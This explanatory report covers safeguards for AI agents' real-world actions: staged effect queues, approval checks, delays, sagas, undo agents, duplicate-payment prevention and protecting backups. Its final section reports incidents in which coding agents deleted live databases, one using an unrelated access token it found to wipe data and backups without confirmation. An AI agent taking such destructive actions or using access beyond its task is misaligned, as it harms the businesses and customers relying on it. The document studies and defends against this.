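2. The agent requests the refunds and emails. The software puts them in a queue, which Cordon's design calls an effect outbox. Each entry records the recipient, the content, the earlier results that went into it, its approval status, and a reference that guards against sending it twice.
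3. When the agent finishes, the software checks the copy and the queue together against the owner's rules. It asks the owner for approval where the rules require it.
4. If the task passes, the software writes down everything it is about to do, moves the changes from the copy to the real system, and releases the queue.
5. If the task fails, the software deletes the copy and cancels the queue. No customer has seen anything.

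The written record in step 4 works like a database's log. If the machine crashes halfway through, Cordon uses the record to finish or undo the local changes. Cordon resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

Forty emails still go out one at a time. If the mail service fails after the 23rd, 17 customers have not been told about the recall. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which messages went out and which failed.

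### Harmful combinations of harmless calls

Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating an outage. It reads a log containing an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. The agent summarises the log, writes a note about the repair, and drafts a message to the team on Slack, a workplace chat service. Reading logs and informing colleagues are normal parts of the job, but if the agent has copied the key from the log into the summary and then into the message, everyone in the channel will receive it.

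Checking each call alone can miss this. When the agent reads the log, there is no message to examine yet. When it sends the message, a filter can search the text for the key but won't find it if the agent has encoded or reworded it.

Cordon records a link whenever one result feeds into another, which here gives the chain log → summary → Slack message. Before the commit, it checks for any chain from secret material to a recipient without permission to receive it. The rule applies even if the key doesn't appear in the message, so it could also stop a harmless summary of a log that contains a key. Tracking the links is also difficult, because a language model's context contains everything it has read, and software can't determine for certain which parts influenced a message.

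Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine types of existing defence with five types of danger. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adapters modelled on the existing defences prevented 14, detected five only after the commit, and missed 26. Cordon intercepted all 45 before the commit.

In one workflow, a helper command added text to a file of remote-login settings. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside a permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. Neither command looked dangerous from the request alone. Cordon ran them in a copy, so it could examine the changed file and count the deletions before any change reached the real files.

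There is reason for some caution about the perfect score. The researchers built the workflows themselves, and the adapters imitated existing defences rather than running the products. The five dangers also closely resemble the rules Cordon enforces. Every workflow was risky, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45.

Tests on ordinary tasks partly answer that last objection. The agent completed 90.0 percent of a set of τ-bench customer-service tasks with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. It completed every task in a Terminal-Bench set either way. But these scores don't measure how often Cordon would stop a harmless message that draws on sensitive material, which would determine how many needless approvals the shop's owner has to give.

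Task-level approval can at least reduce the number of prompts and the approval fatigue described earlier. When the testers approved everything, the 45 workflows produced an average of one approval request each. The average task took 31.35 seconds, including the wait for approval, compared with 25.55 without Cordon. When the testers rejected the risky actions, the average fell to 23.64 seconds because the agent stopped sooner. Each approval covers one action, one recipient and a limited time, so approving the recall emails wouldn't allow the agent to email the same customers next week.

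In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, run without a language model, Cordon undid local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and every task could continue afterwards. Restoring the files with Git took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, and none of the tasks could continue. A more thorough Git cleanup let 12 of the 15 continue but did not restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback is fast partly because Cordon does some of the work in advance. The whole sequence, from the failed step to the check that the task could continue, took longer with Cordon (179 milliseconds) than with the simple Git restore (about 100).

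### Comparing the result with the approval

Rules against leaking secrets or deleting many files catch only dangers that someone has anticipated. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that instead checks the changes an action made against the changes the application approved.

In their example, the application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". A database trigger, which is a rule that automatically makes a further change, also adds a notification. The agent's command returns success, but EffectMatch has kept the transaction open. It finds two changes where the approval covers one, so it cancels both.

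If A is the approved set of changes and E the set that the software observed, there are three possible results:

- **Exact:** E is complete and E = A, so the change can commit if the approval is still valid.
- **Diverged:** E is complete and E ≠ A, so the software cancels the change if it still can.
- **Indeterminate:** the software can't establish that E is complete, so it stops all work that depends on the result.

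Both sets count repetitions, so two refunds don't match an approval for one. The indeterminate result is especially useful with outside services. If the payment company's reply to a refund request gets lost, the shop doesn't know whether the customer has the money. Treating the lost reply as a failure could lead to a second refund, while treating it as a success could leave the customer without one.

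Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 206 public business tasks. In these tests, it allowed every correct execution and prevented every incorrect commit. In a stricter test, they used only the request and the initial data to write the approvals for twelve tasks before the agent acted. EffectMatch rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

A match proves more when the comparison is more detailed. For the invoice, EffectMatch compared only the type of change, the table and the number of changes, so updates to the forty orders for the wrong lamp would match an approval to update the right ones. To catch that error, the shop would need the more detailed comparison, which includes individual records and their new values. Even the detailed comparison would find an exact match if the owner had approved the wrong model number.

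### GitHub's queue of outgoing effects

GitHub, a platform where programmers store and discuss code, already uses a queue of this kind. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows can read a project but can't write to it. Its requests to post a comment, report a problem or propose a code change go into a buffer. After the agent exits, software filters out the types of operation that the workflow's author hasn't allowed. It also enforces limits, such as three proposed code changes per run, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses.

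A second AI agent then examines the buffered requests for leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. This agent has no write access. Separate programs with write permission carry out the requests, but only if the agent approves. By default, the second agent runs on the same AI engine as the first, so the two may share weaknesses.

The shop should copy this separation of permissions before anything else, because an agent that holds the payment company's key can bypass the queue. Only the program that releases the queue should hold that key and the password for the mail service.

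Queued output can still go out without a person reading it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that some configurations publish content or merge code automatically. GitHub's software also doesn't undo a successful operation if a later one fails.

### Waiting for earlier work to finish

A task can pass its check and still do harm if another task is changing the same records. Suppose one of the shop's agents is cancelling order 1182 while another changes the order's delivery address and prepares a confirmation email. If both tasks commit, the customer receives a confirmation for a cancelled order.

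Atomix prevents this with a rule about timing. First, the software that runs the agents closes the task's list of effects and of the records it has read. Mohammadi and colleagues call this sealing, and any later addition aborts the task. Next, the software waits until no earlier task can still affect those records. Each task has a number that fixes its place in the order, and each record r has a marker, frontier(r). The marker advances to a number e only when every task that has a number below e and touches r has finished. A task T with number e(T) may commit when

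frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every record r that T has read or will change.

Before releasing anything, Atomix also checks whether another task has changed a record since T read it. If so, it aborts T and retries it with current information.

In the example, the cancellation is task 7 and the address change is task 8, which has to wait for task 7. By the time task 7 finishes, task 8's information is out of date, so Atomix discards the email and restarts task 8, and the agent finds that the order no longer exists. A task that concerns only order 1190 doesn't have to wait for either. Locking the whole workflow would also be safe, but in a test where four agents worked on separate orders, it made tasks wait an average of 45 milliseconds, while Atomix caused no such wait.

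The software that runs the agents has to advance the markers correctly. All 200 trials committed out of order when the researchers advanced the markers too early, and all 200 stayed blocked when they never advanced them.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with several older approaches in two tests. In the first, GPT-4.1 worked on simulated retail tasks while each tool call had a 30 percent chance of a fault, such as a lost reply after an action had taken effect. A run counted as a clean success only if the final data contained no leftovers or duplicates. In the second, workflows prepared emails that the software was supposed to discard, for example because another step had failed.

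| Method | Clean task success with 30 percent faults | Invalid emails released, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57 percent | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 53 percent | 200 |
| Compensate after a failure | 7 percent | 400 |
| Reserve first, then confirm or cancel | 3 percent | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 3 percent | 0 |
| No transactions | 0 percent | 500 |

Two other methods scored 3 and 7 percent in the first test. In the second test, every method also delivered all 500 valid emails, so none scored zero by blocking every email.

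The 57 and 53 percent are 17 and 16 tasks out of 30, which is effectively a tie. A larger comparison of 114 runs per method, with 10 percent faults, also found no clear difference. The two methods did differ in the email test, because replaying a failed task can send its message again. Reserving first and locking with a log matched Atomix on that test, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The researchers wrote their own versions of all these methods and deliberately set extreme fault rates, so the percentages don't predict how a shop's agent would perform.

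The results also depend on the tool labels described earlier. When the researchers gave the email tool a label that allowed immediate sending, it released 300 of the 500 invalid emails. In another test, listing too few of the records a task depended on led to conflicting changes in 66 of 200 trials.

Atomix doesn't check whether an action is sensible. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid actions, but it stopped all 22 once the researchers added a check of the actions' content.

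### How much work to commit at once

Cordon commits nothing until the whole task is finished. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend committing the smallest group of actions whose effects belong together, usually one phase of the agent's work. *Agentic Transaction* describes a data-analysis agent that commits in still smaller units. In each cycle, the agent explores the data, runs code and has the result checked. If the result passes, it becomes part of the workspace; otherwise the agent can try again up to twice.

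For this agent, atomicity means that later steps build only on work that has passed a check. Isolation keeps simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other, as in a database, but also keeps a failed attempt's files and conversation away from later steps. The agent still receives feedback from the failed check, much like the notes that helped agents recover from dead ends.

The check combines error messages, a review by a language model, and a measure of whether the code depends on the evidence the agent has gathered. For this measure, a small language model assigns a probability pᵢ to each of the n tokens, or pieces of text, in a passage of code. Its confidence in the passage is

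c = exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

The system calculates c once with the evidence in the small model's context and once without it. If the two values are close, the evidence made little difference to the code and the agent may have ignored it, so the system triggers a retry.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6 percent and Claude Code scored 64.0 percent, both using the model Qwen3.5-397B. With GLM-5.2 the gap was smaller, 77.4 to 74.2 percent, and the average cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. In a separate test on the environmental tasks, letting failed attempts into the workspace and memory reduced the score from 90.0 to 78.3 percent, so failed attempts can do harm even when nothing leaves the computer.

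Small units have a disadvantage for payments and messages to customers, which none of these tasks involved. If the outage agent committed its summary in one unit and its Slack message in another, a check of the second unit alone would miss the connection to the log. The shop can accept page edits into its working copy one at a time, but it should hold the refunds and emails until the whole recall has passed its checks.

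### Acting on provisional replies

While an email waits in the queue, the agent still needs a response to its request. Atomix reports that the message is queued, and GitHub returns an identifier that confirms only that its software has recorded the request. If the agent mistakes either response for success, it may tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the owner is about to cancel it. Cordon's model therefore treats the agent's final answer to the user as another outgoing effect that must pass the same check.

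The agent may also need a value that doesn't exist yet, such as the refund number it has to quote in an email. GitHub solves a similar problem with temporary identifiers. When an agent requests a new ticket in Jira, a task-tracking program, it receives one to use in later requests about that ticket. The agent can also specify that one operation should run only if another has succeeded. The shop's agent could write forty emails with a placeholder for each refund number. The release program would issue each refund and, if it succeeded, insert the number and send the email.

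A placeholder is enough when the agent only has to copy the missing value, but not when it has to make a decision based on the reply. For example, the payment company might reject a refund to an expired card, and the customer would need another way to receive the money. The shop then has to release the refunds, let the agent read the results, and stage the emails as a second task. The owner reviews twice, and she can no longer cancel the refunds if the emails reveal a mistake.

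### Delay as a way to catch mistakes

A staged action can also run automatically after a fixed delay unless someone cancels it, rather than waiting for approval. This suits actions that are numerous and usually correct, because the owner has to intervene only when something is wrong.

Many services already include such a delay.

| Service | What happens immediately | Time to change one's mind |
|---|---|---|
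| Undo Send in Gmail | Nothing, because the message waits | 5 to 30 seconds |
| Soft deletion in Google Cloud Storage | The file disappears from ordinary view | 7 days by default |
| Deleting an encryption key in Amazon's key management service | The key stops working | 7 to 30 days |
| Closing an Amazon cloud account | Normal access to its services ends | 90 days |

The services differ in what people can notice during the delay. Destroying an encryption key makes the data it protects permanently unreadable, so Amazon disables the key first. Any program that still needs the key fails, and someone can investigate and cancel the deletion. Soft deletion is similar, since an employee who looks for a deleted file finds it missing.

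Undo Send gives no such warning. During the delay, customers haven't received the email and can't complain about it, so only the sender can catch a mistake. Thirty seconds may be enough for a person who spots an error just after clicking "send", but it is little help when an agent sends emails overnight. The shop would need its own queue with a longer delay.

### How long the delay should be

The right length depends on how quickly someone, or some automatic check, finds mistakes. Suppose this takes μ minutes on average, and the chance of finding a mistake in the next minute stays the same however long it has already gone unnoticed. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution, and a delay of w minutes catches the share

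P = 1 − e^(−w/μ).

If detection takes 10 minutes on average, a delay of 30 minutes catches 1 − e^(−3), or about 95 percent, of mistakes. A delay of 46 minutes catches about 99 percent, and 69 minutes about 99.9 percent. Each additional 23 minutes catches 90 percent of the mistakes that would otherwise get through. If detection took 5 minutes on average, half the delay would catch the same share of mistakes.

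The formula works only if someone or something checks the queued actions during the delay. A 30-minute delay that starts at two in the morning ends long before the owner wakes up. The shop can count only the minutes when someone is on duty toward the delay, or run an automatic check on everything in the queue.

Some mistakes also escape every available check. If the checks can find only a share d of all mistakes, the share they catch during the delay is d(1 − e^(−w/μ)). With d = 0.6, they catch 57 percent in 30 minutes, and extending the delay to 46 minutes adds only about two percentage points. Improving the checks so that d = 0.9 would raise the share caught in 30 minutes to about 86 percent.

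A few mistakes can also take much longer to find than the average suggests. If nine mistakes in ten take 5 minutes on average and the rest average 55, the overall average is still 10 minutes, but a 46-minute delay catches about 96 percent of mistakes instead of 99. Reaching 99 percent would take more than two hours. The shop should therefore check how long its slowest detections took, leaving out any mistake it learned about from customers after release.

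### The cost of waiting

A delay holds up correct actions as well as mistakes, and circumstances can change in the meantime. As Zheng and colleagues showed for outdated plans, a change doesn't always make an action unsafe. A queued refund can still be paid if the customer corrects the spelling of her name, but not if an employee has already issued it over the phone. Just before paying, the release program should check that the order is still awaiting a refund.

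The owner can weigh late service against mistakes with a simple calculation. Let p be the share of emails that are wrong, L the loss from sending a wrong one, and c the cost of delaying an email by one minute. If the checks eventually find every mistake, the expected cost per email is about

c·w + p·L·e^(−w/μ).

The first part grows with the delay and the second shrinks. The total is smallest at

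w = μ ln(pL/(cμ)),

or at no delay if this is negative. Suppose 1 percent of emails are wrong, each wrong one costs the shop £20, and detection takes 10 minutes on average. If a minute's delay costs £0.002 per email, the best delay is 10 × ln(0.20/0.02), or about 23 minutes. If it costs £0.02, because customers are waiting for the message, the best delay is zero.

A recall warning is urgent in this sense, because someone may be using a lamp that can overheat while the emails wait in the queue. A wrong warning is also harmful, because the people who have the dangerous lamp would not be warned. The owner should check the model number and the list of recipients as soon as the emails enter the queue, then release the emails immediately. The refunds can wait for half an hour.

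## Compensating for actions on outside services

Once the shop releases a staged refund or courier booking, another company holds the record, so the shop can't restore it from a checkpoint. The shop can only request a further action, such as a cancellation, on the other company's terms.

### Sagas

The usual way to organise such requests comes from databases. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) considers jobs that take hours or days, such as preparing a bank's monthly statements. If a database runs such a job as one transaction, the job holds on to records until it finishes and delays shorter transactions. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting the job into a series of transactions, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database guarantees that either all the transactions finish or compensating transactions amend the ones that did.

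Let T₁, …, Tₙ be the steps and C₁, …, Cₙ their compensations. If step Tⱼ fails, the database runs

T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁.

Tⱼ itself needs no compensation, because a failed transaction changes nothing.

Suppose a customer orders the shop's last green lamp for £40.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the lamp | Put the lamp back on sale |
| 2 | Charge the customer's card £40 | Refund £40 |
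| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the booking |

The first two steps succeed, but the courier rejects the booking because it doesn't deliver to the customer's island. The shop's software refunds the £40, then puts the lamp back on sale. Undoing the steps in reverse order protects the customer. If the software released the lamp first and the refund then failed, someone else could buy the lamp before the first customer got the £40 back.

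### What the guarantee leaves out

Each step of a saga commits as soon as it finishes, so other people can act on a state that the saga later undoes. While the lamp is reserved, a second customer may see that it is sold out and buy one elsewhere, and putting the lamp back on sale won't recover that lost sale.

A compensation can also fail. If the payment company's service is down, the software has to keep trying, so repeating the compensation must be harmless. *Rollback on Failures*, from the software company Restate, gives an example with AI agents that book travel. Each tool adds the cancellation to a list before it sends the booking request, so the booking can still be cancelled if the service makes it but the reply gets lost. The cancellation may also run when no booking was made, and it has to handle that case safely. Some failures are permanent, such as a refund to a closed account,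 and then a person has to find another way to return the money.

Even a successful compensation can leave some effects of the original action in place. The payment company may keep its fee for the original charge. If the shop has already emailed "your lamp is on its way", the customer may have told someone to expect a parcel. If she orders again a week later, the price may have risen to £45.

A saga also compensates only when something reports a failure. If the agent charges the wrong customer, all three steps still succeed and the saga ends normally. The shop should therefore keep the list of compensations after the saga finishes, for at least as long as the other companies accept cancellations, so that the owner can run them when she discovers the mistake.

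The shop can reduce the need for compensation by changing the order of the steps. Suppose 5 percent of courier bookings and 1 percent of card payments fail. Refunding a charge costs the shop £0.80 in fees, and cancelling a courier costs £2. If the shop charges the card first, the expected cost per order is 0.99 × 0.05 × £0.80, or about 4p. If it books the courier first, the expected cost is 0.95 × 0.01 × £2, or about 2p, even though each cancellation costs more than a refund. Booking the courier first also means the customer on the island is never charged.

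### Sagas for several agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to tasks that several AI agents plan together. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a $5,000 budget. Separate agents book flights, hotels and trains, and the compensation for each type of booking is to cancel it, "with applicable fees" for flights.

SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which others. If the train from Berlin to Cologne is sold out, a plain saga would cancel the Berlin hotel and the flight from San Francisco. SagaLLM can keep both, because neither is recorded as depending on the train. The agents can then replan only the affected part, and the user approves the new plan before booking resumes.

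The system stores the details needed for a later cancellation, such as confirmation numbers and deadlines, outside the agents' conversations, because agents can lose track of what has already been done. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, friends were collecting passengers and running errands before a wedding when an accident tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, made a new plan in which a driver left for the airport at 1:05 p.m., although under the existing schedule he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that makes this kind of mistake could also cancel the wrong booking or fail to cancel one that exists.

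The evidence for SagaLLM is thin. Chang and Geng tested it on four planning problems and reported example schedules but no success rates. The agents rearranged imaginary plans, so the tests don't show whether the compensations would work with real airlines and hotels.

Kang and colleagues included a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensations in their tests of POLAR. This version raised the average task score in seven of the eighteen combinations of model and task type. Four of the seven involved airline tasks, where cancelling is a normal operation, and only one involved retail tasks. Because the simplified version left out much of SagaLLM, the scores are better evidence about the list of compensations than about the whole design.

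### An undo agent for cloud repairs

Undo is easier when an agent is repairing a cloud service, because the operator controls most of what the agent changes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent detects a fault, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse.

STRATUS measures the severity of a fault as a weighted sum,

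μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and L the number of unhealthy machines. Each attempted repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands. STRATUS keeps the result if the system is still running and μ is no higher than before the attempt. Otherwise, it undoes every command.

Severity can rise during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade takes it from 15 to 22 and then down to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. When the new software is faulty, severity climbs to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. Since no attempt ends at a higher severity than it started, a series of attempts can't leave the system worse than the original fault did. This guarantee holds only if a single agent makes changes at a time and undo restores the earlier state exactly. It doesn't protect users during an attempt. The upgrade begins by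 shutting down every running copy of a program, which its users would notice.

STRATUS records the old state of each resource that a command changes. Its undo agent restores these states, starting with the most recent, and makes no decisions of its own. This works well on Kubernetes, which continually adjusts the running system to match a stored description, so restoring the old description is often enough. STRATUS refuses commands that can't be undone, or replaces them with ones that can. For example, when the repair agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead.

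The researchers tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 13 simulated faults from the benchmark AIOpsLab.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then try another repair | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Try another repair without undoing the last | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

The best competing agent repaired six of the thirteen faults. Retrying without undo repaired only one more fault than a single attempt and took the longest, probably because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. The sample is small, but the difference between nine and three repairs is large.

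On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS repaired nine of 18 faults (50 percent), while the benchmark's own agent repaired about 9 percent. This result is less informative because in eight of the problems the simulated fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected program, whereas many real faults would return after a restart. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, treats STRATUS's guarantee as a form of rollback and notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from test systems and code repositories.

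The shop can copy the rule of refusing any action that has no undo when the agent works on its own database and website. With outside services, the rule would block most of what the shop wants the agent to do, including refunds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that actions involving external systems are difficult to undo exactly. The shop also has no equivalent of the severity score. A refund to the wrong customer raises no alert, so nothing would trigger an undo.

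### Who should write the compensation

In Restate's example, the developer who connects the hotel-booking tool also writes the code that cancels a booking. The language model selects what to book, but if the task fails, ordinary code runs the cancellations in reverse order. The developer can test this code before customers use it.

A language model could instead work out the compensation itself. Gyawali and colleagues mention GoEX, an earlier system in which a model supplies the reversals. This saves developers work when an agent uses hundreds of tools, and the model may find a solution they didn't anticipate. But a model that misunderstood the task may also misunderstand how to reverse it. It may assume that a booking is refundable, or try to recover money by charging the customer's card again without permission.

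Kang and colleagues say that a model writes SagaLLM's compensations, although their travel example gives a fixed cancellation for each type of booking. In POLAR, a model can draft a description of how tools reverse each other, but the software does not use the draft until someone approves it.

The shop's developer should write and test the compensations for payments, stock and courier bookings, which the agent will use every day. The model can suggest what to do in unusual cases, such as a refund to a closed account, as long as the owner approves the suggestion. The STRATUS researchers are also exploring whether a language model could choose to undo only some of the recorded commands. That could preserve useful work, but it would be less simple than returning to a known state.

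### Services that offer their own undo

The developer of the shop's software can only guess at some of a courier's rules. Gyawali and colleagues propose that the service itself provide an undo for each call. The service's developers would write it, since they know what a cancellation involves.

Each reply would include an "undo context", the proposal's term for the information needed to request the undo and any conditions, such as a deadline. A courier might reply that the shop can cancel booking 553 until 4 p.m. Some services might cancel an action but not refund the shop, and others might offer no undo.

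Services often call other services, so they would have to combine their conditions. If the courier buys insurance that it can cancel only until 3 p.m., it should tell the shop 3 p.m. In general, if the services involved have deadlines d₁, …, dₖ, the combined deadline is

d = min(d₁, …, dₖ).

The proposal would give the shop an exact recovery window for each action, so the software could, for instance, remind the owner at 2:30 p.m. to review the day's bookings. But the shop would learn the conditions only after making the call, too late to stage the action instead. Services should therefore also publish their usual conditions in advance. Gyawali and colleagues suggest undo calls as future work and have not built them.

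### Rollback as shared infrastructure

Services also need a reason to offer undo. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses rollback as something that many businesses might share, like a payment network. It would include ways to reverse an action and to request the reversal. Banks can already void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies can take down posts. Agents might considerably increase the number of requests, for example if attackers often hijack them.

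Besides correcting individual mistakes, shared rollback could let the operator of a messaging service remove every copy of a malicious message that had spread from agent to agent. Two people could also let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

Merchants may resist offering rollback, since they can't easily predict demand if customers' agents cancel orders at varying rates. Someone also has to review rollback requests, which takes staff or computing time. Governments could require rollback where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. US law already gives consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

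Easy rollback could make people careless, which economists call moral hazard. If the payment company reversed every mistaken refund for free, the shop would have less reason to check its agent's work, and the payment company would bear the cost. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests borrowing from insurance by charging users a premium or making them pay part of each loss. For example, the shop might pay the first £20 of every reversal. Access could also depend on the agent's past reliability, though the paper leaves open whether this is practical and how people might abuse rollback. A dishonest buyer could keep a lamp and claim that his agent had ordered it by mistake, so a reversal would need to depend on the lamp's return.

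### Repeated actions after a restore

Recovery can itself cause mistakes that need compensation. The *ACRFence* experiment showed that an agent restored to a checkpoint from before a payment may request the payment again with a new identifier (often called an idempotency key), so it goes out twice. Making the model's output as predictable as possible doesn't solve the problem, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change it.

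Zheng and colleagues collected reports from twelve agent frameworks, including resent emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n, two tools for building automated tasks. Google warns in the documentation for its own framework that returning to an earlier point in a session doesn't undo outside effects. The collected reports don't show how often the problem occurs, and some have causes other than a restore, such as a tool running again after an approval.

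The shop can prevent most repeats by keeping the identifier and the record of the refund outside the agent's control. The program that issues refunds for the lamp recall could work as follows.

1. It builds the identifier from facts that stay the same after a restore, such as `recall-17/order-1182/item-1/refund`.
2. It writes the identifier, amount and recipient to a log that a restore of the agent or the shop's database can't change.
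3. It sends the request with that identifier and adds the payment company's reply to the log.
4. If the agent asks for the same refund again, the program finds the log entry and returns the saved reply.

The identifier includes the item because a customer who bought two lamps is entitled to two refunds. If the log shows a request without a reply, the program can safely send it again under the same identifier while the payment company still has that identifier on record. Once the record is gone, the program should first check with the company whether the payment was made. Compensations need fixed identifiers too, or the £40 refund for the undeliverable lamp could go out twice.

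The restored agent may also request something slightly different, such as a refund of £45 instead of £40. That could be a legitimate correction or a second payment for the same lamp. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that records irreversible tool calls. After a restore, it uses a small language model to compare new requests with the record. The model ignores details that normally vary, such as a timestamp, and compares those that show what the agent intends, such as the recipient. ACRFence returns the earlier reply if the requests mean the same thing. Otherwise, it blocks the new request until someone explicitly starts a separate line of work.

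Zheng and colleagues tested the failure but did not build or test ACRFence. They acknowledge that the language model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could deceive it. For a few familiar tools, the shop can use ordinary code instead of a language model to compare the order, amount and recipient, and send any difference to the owner.

Approvals can come back after a restore in the same way. Suppose the owner approves deleting one customer's record, and the agent deletes it. If she then restores the agent to a checkpoint from just after the approval, the approval in its context looks unused again, and the agent might apply it to another customer. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

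The list of used approvals also has to survive a restore. Zheng and colleagues cite a report about Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and access keys, in which a single-use access token reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot. The shop should therefore keep the list with the log of outside effects, separate from the database it restores.

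## Protecting backups from the agent and testing recovery

The shop's refund log, list of used approvals and backups help only if the agent can't delete them. An agent that can change the live database can often reach the backups too, sometimes without the owner knowing it has that access.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking, payment and vehicle management software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its founder was using Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's test environment. According to Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS.

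To do this, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the live database in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

The volume also held its own backups, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

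Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed the recovery and said it took 30 minutes from the time Cooper stepped in. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the data as recovered "apparently in full". Two earlier accounts are therefore out of date. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, described three months of data as permanently lost, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover it.

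It's less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. He also writes that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable, which suggests that some of them still existed. Either way, PocketOS depended on a copy that it couldn't restore without Railway's help, so the deletion is R3 (hard to recover) in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, not R4 (irreversible).

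Railway already gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion made on its website, but it carried out deletion requests from programs immediately. It now applies the 48-hour delay to both, and delays the deletion of backups too. Crane complained that every token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that its setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Crane also wants limits by type of operation, so that a token for managing domains can't delete a database.

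The delay protects a live database fairly well, because deleting the database stops the website from working and somebody notices. But deleting a backup has no visible effect. If the shop's agent deleted the backups at 5 p.m. on a Friday, they would be gone for good at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before the owner came back to work.

### Two later losses

In July 2026 a developer reported that an agent using Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal project. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) traces the case to that one person's Reddit post, so the details are unconfirmed. The agent was using Prisma, a program for changing the structure of databases. Older versions of Prisma use a disposable "shadow" database, which they wipe at the start of each run without asking, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* on Prisma's website.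 The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, whose name suggests a harmless comparison, but gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups saved only part of the data. The developer could restore most of the rest from other sources but still had to rebuild the site.

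The second case may not involve an agent. In October the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated the claim but added that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". Priestley (2026) confirms in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement. The production company, Mastiff, declined to comment, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*.

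TV4 does confirm that a backup failed. The raw footage survived, so editors are cutting the season again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027. With a working backup, it would have mattered much less who or what deleted the edit.

### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

The shop should keep its backups with a different company from the one that hosts its website, under a login that neither the agent nor the website uses. Ideally, the backup company's software connects to the shop's database with read-only access and copies the data out, so the shop's server holds no password for the backups. If the server has to send the copies itself, its key should allow it to add new files but not to overwrite or delete old ones.

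The owner also has to keep the backup login off every machine the agent can search, since the PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file. To check this, she can log in with the agent's permissions, collect every key she finds, and try to delete a test backup with each one. If the backups are encrypted, the decryption key needs the same protection, because deleting it would make every copy unreadable.

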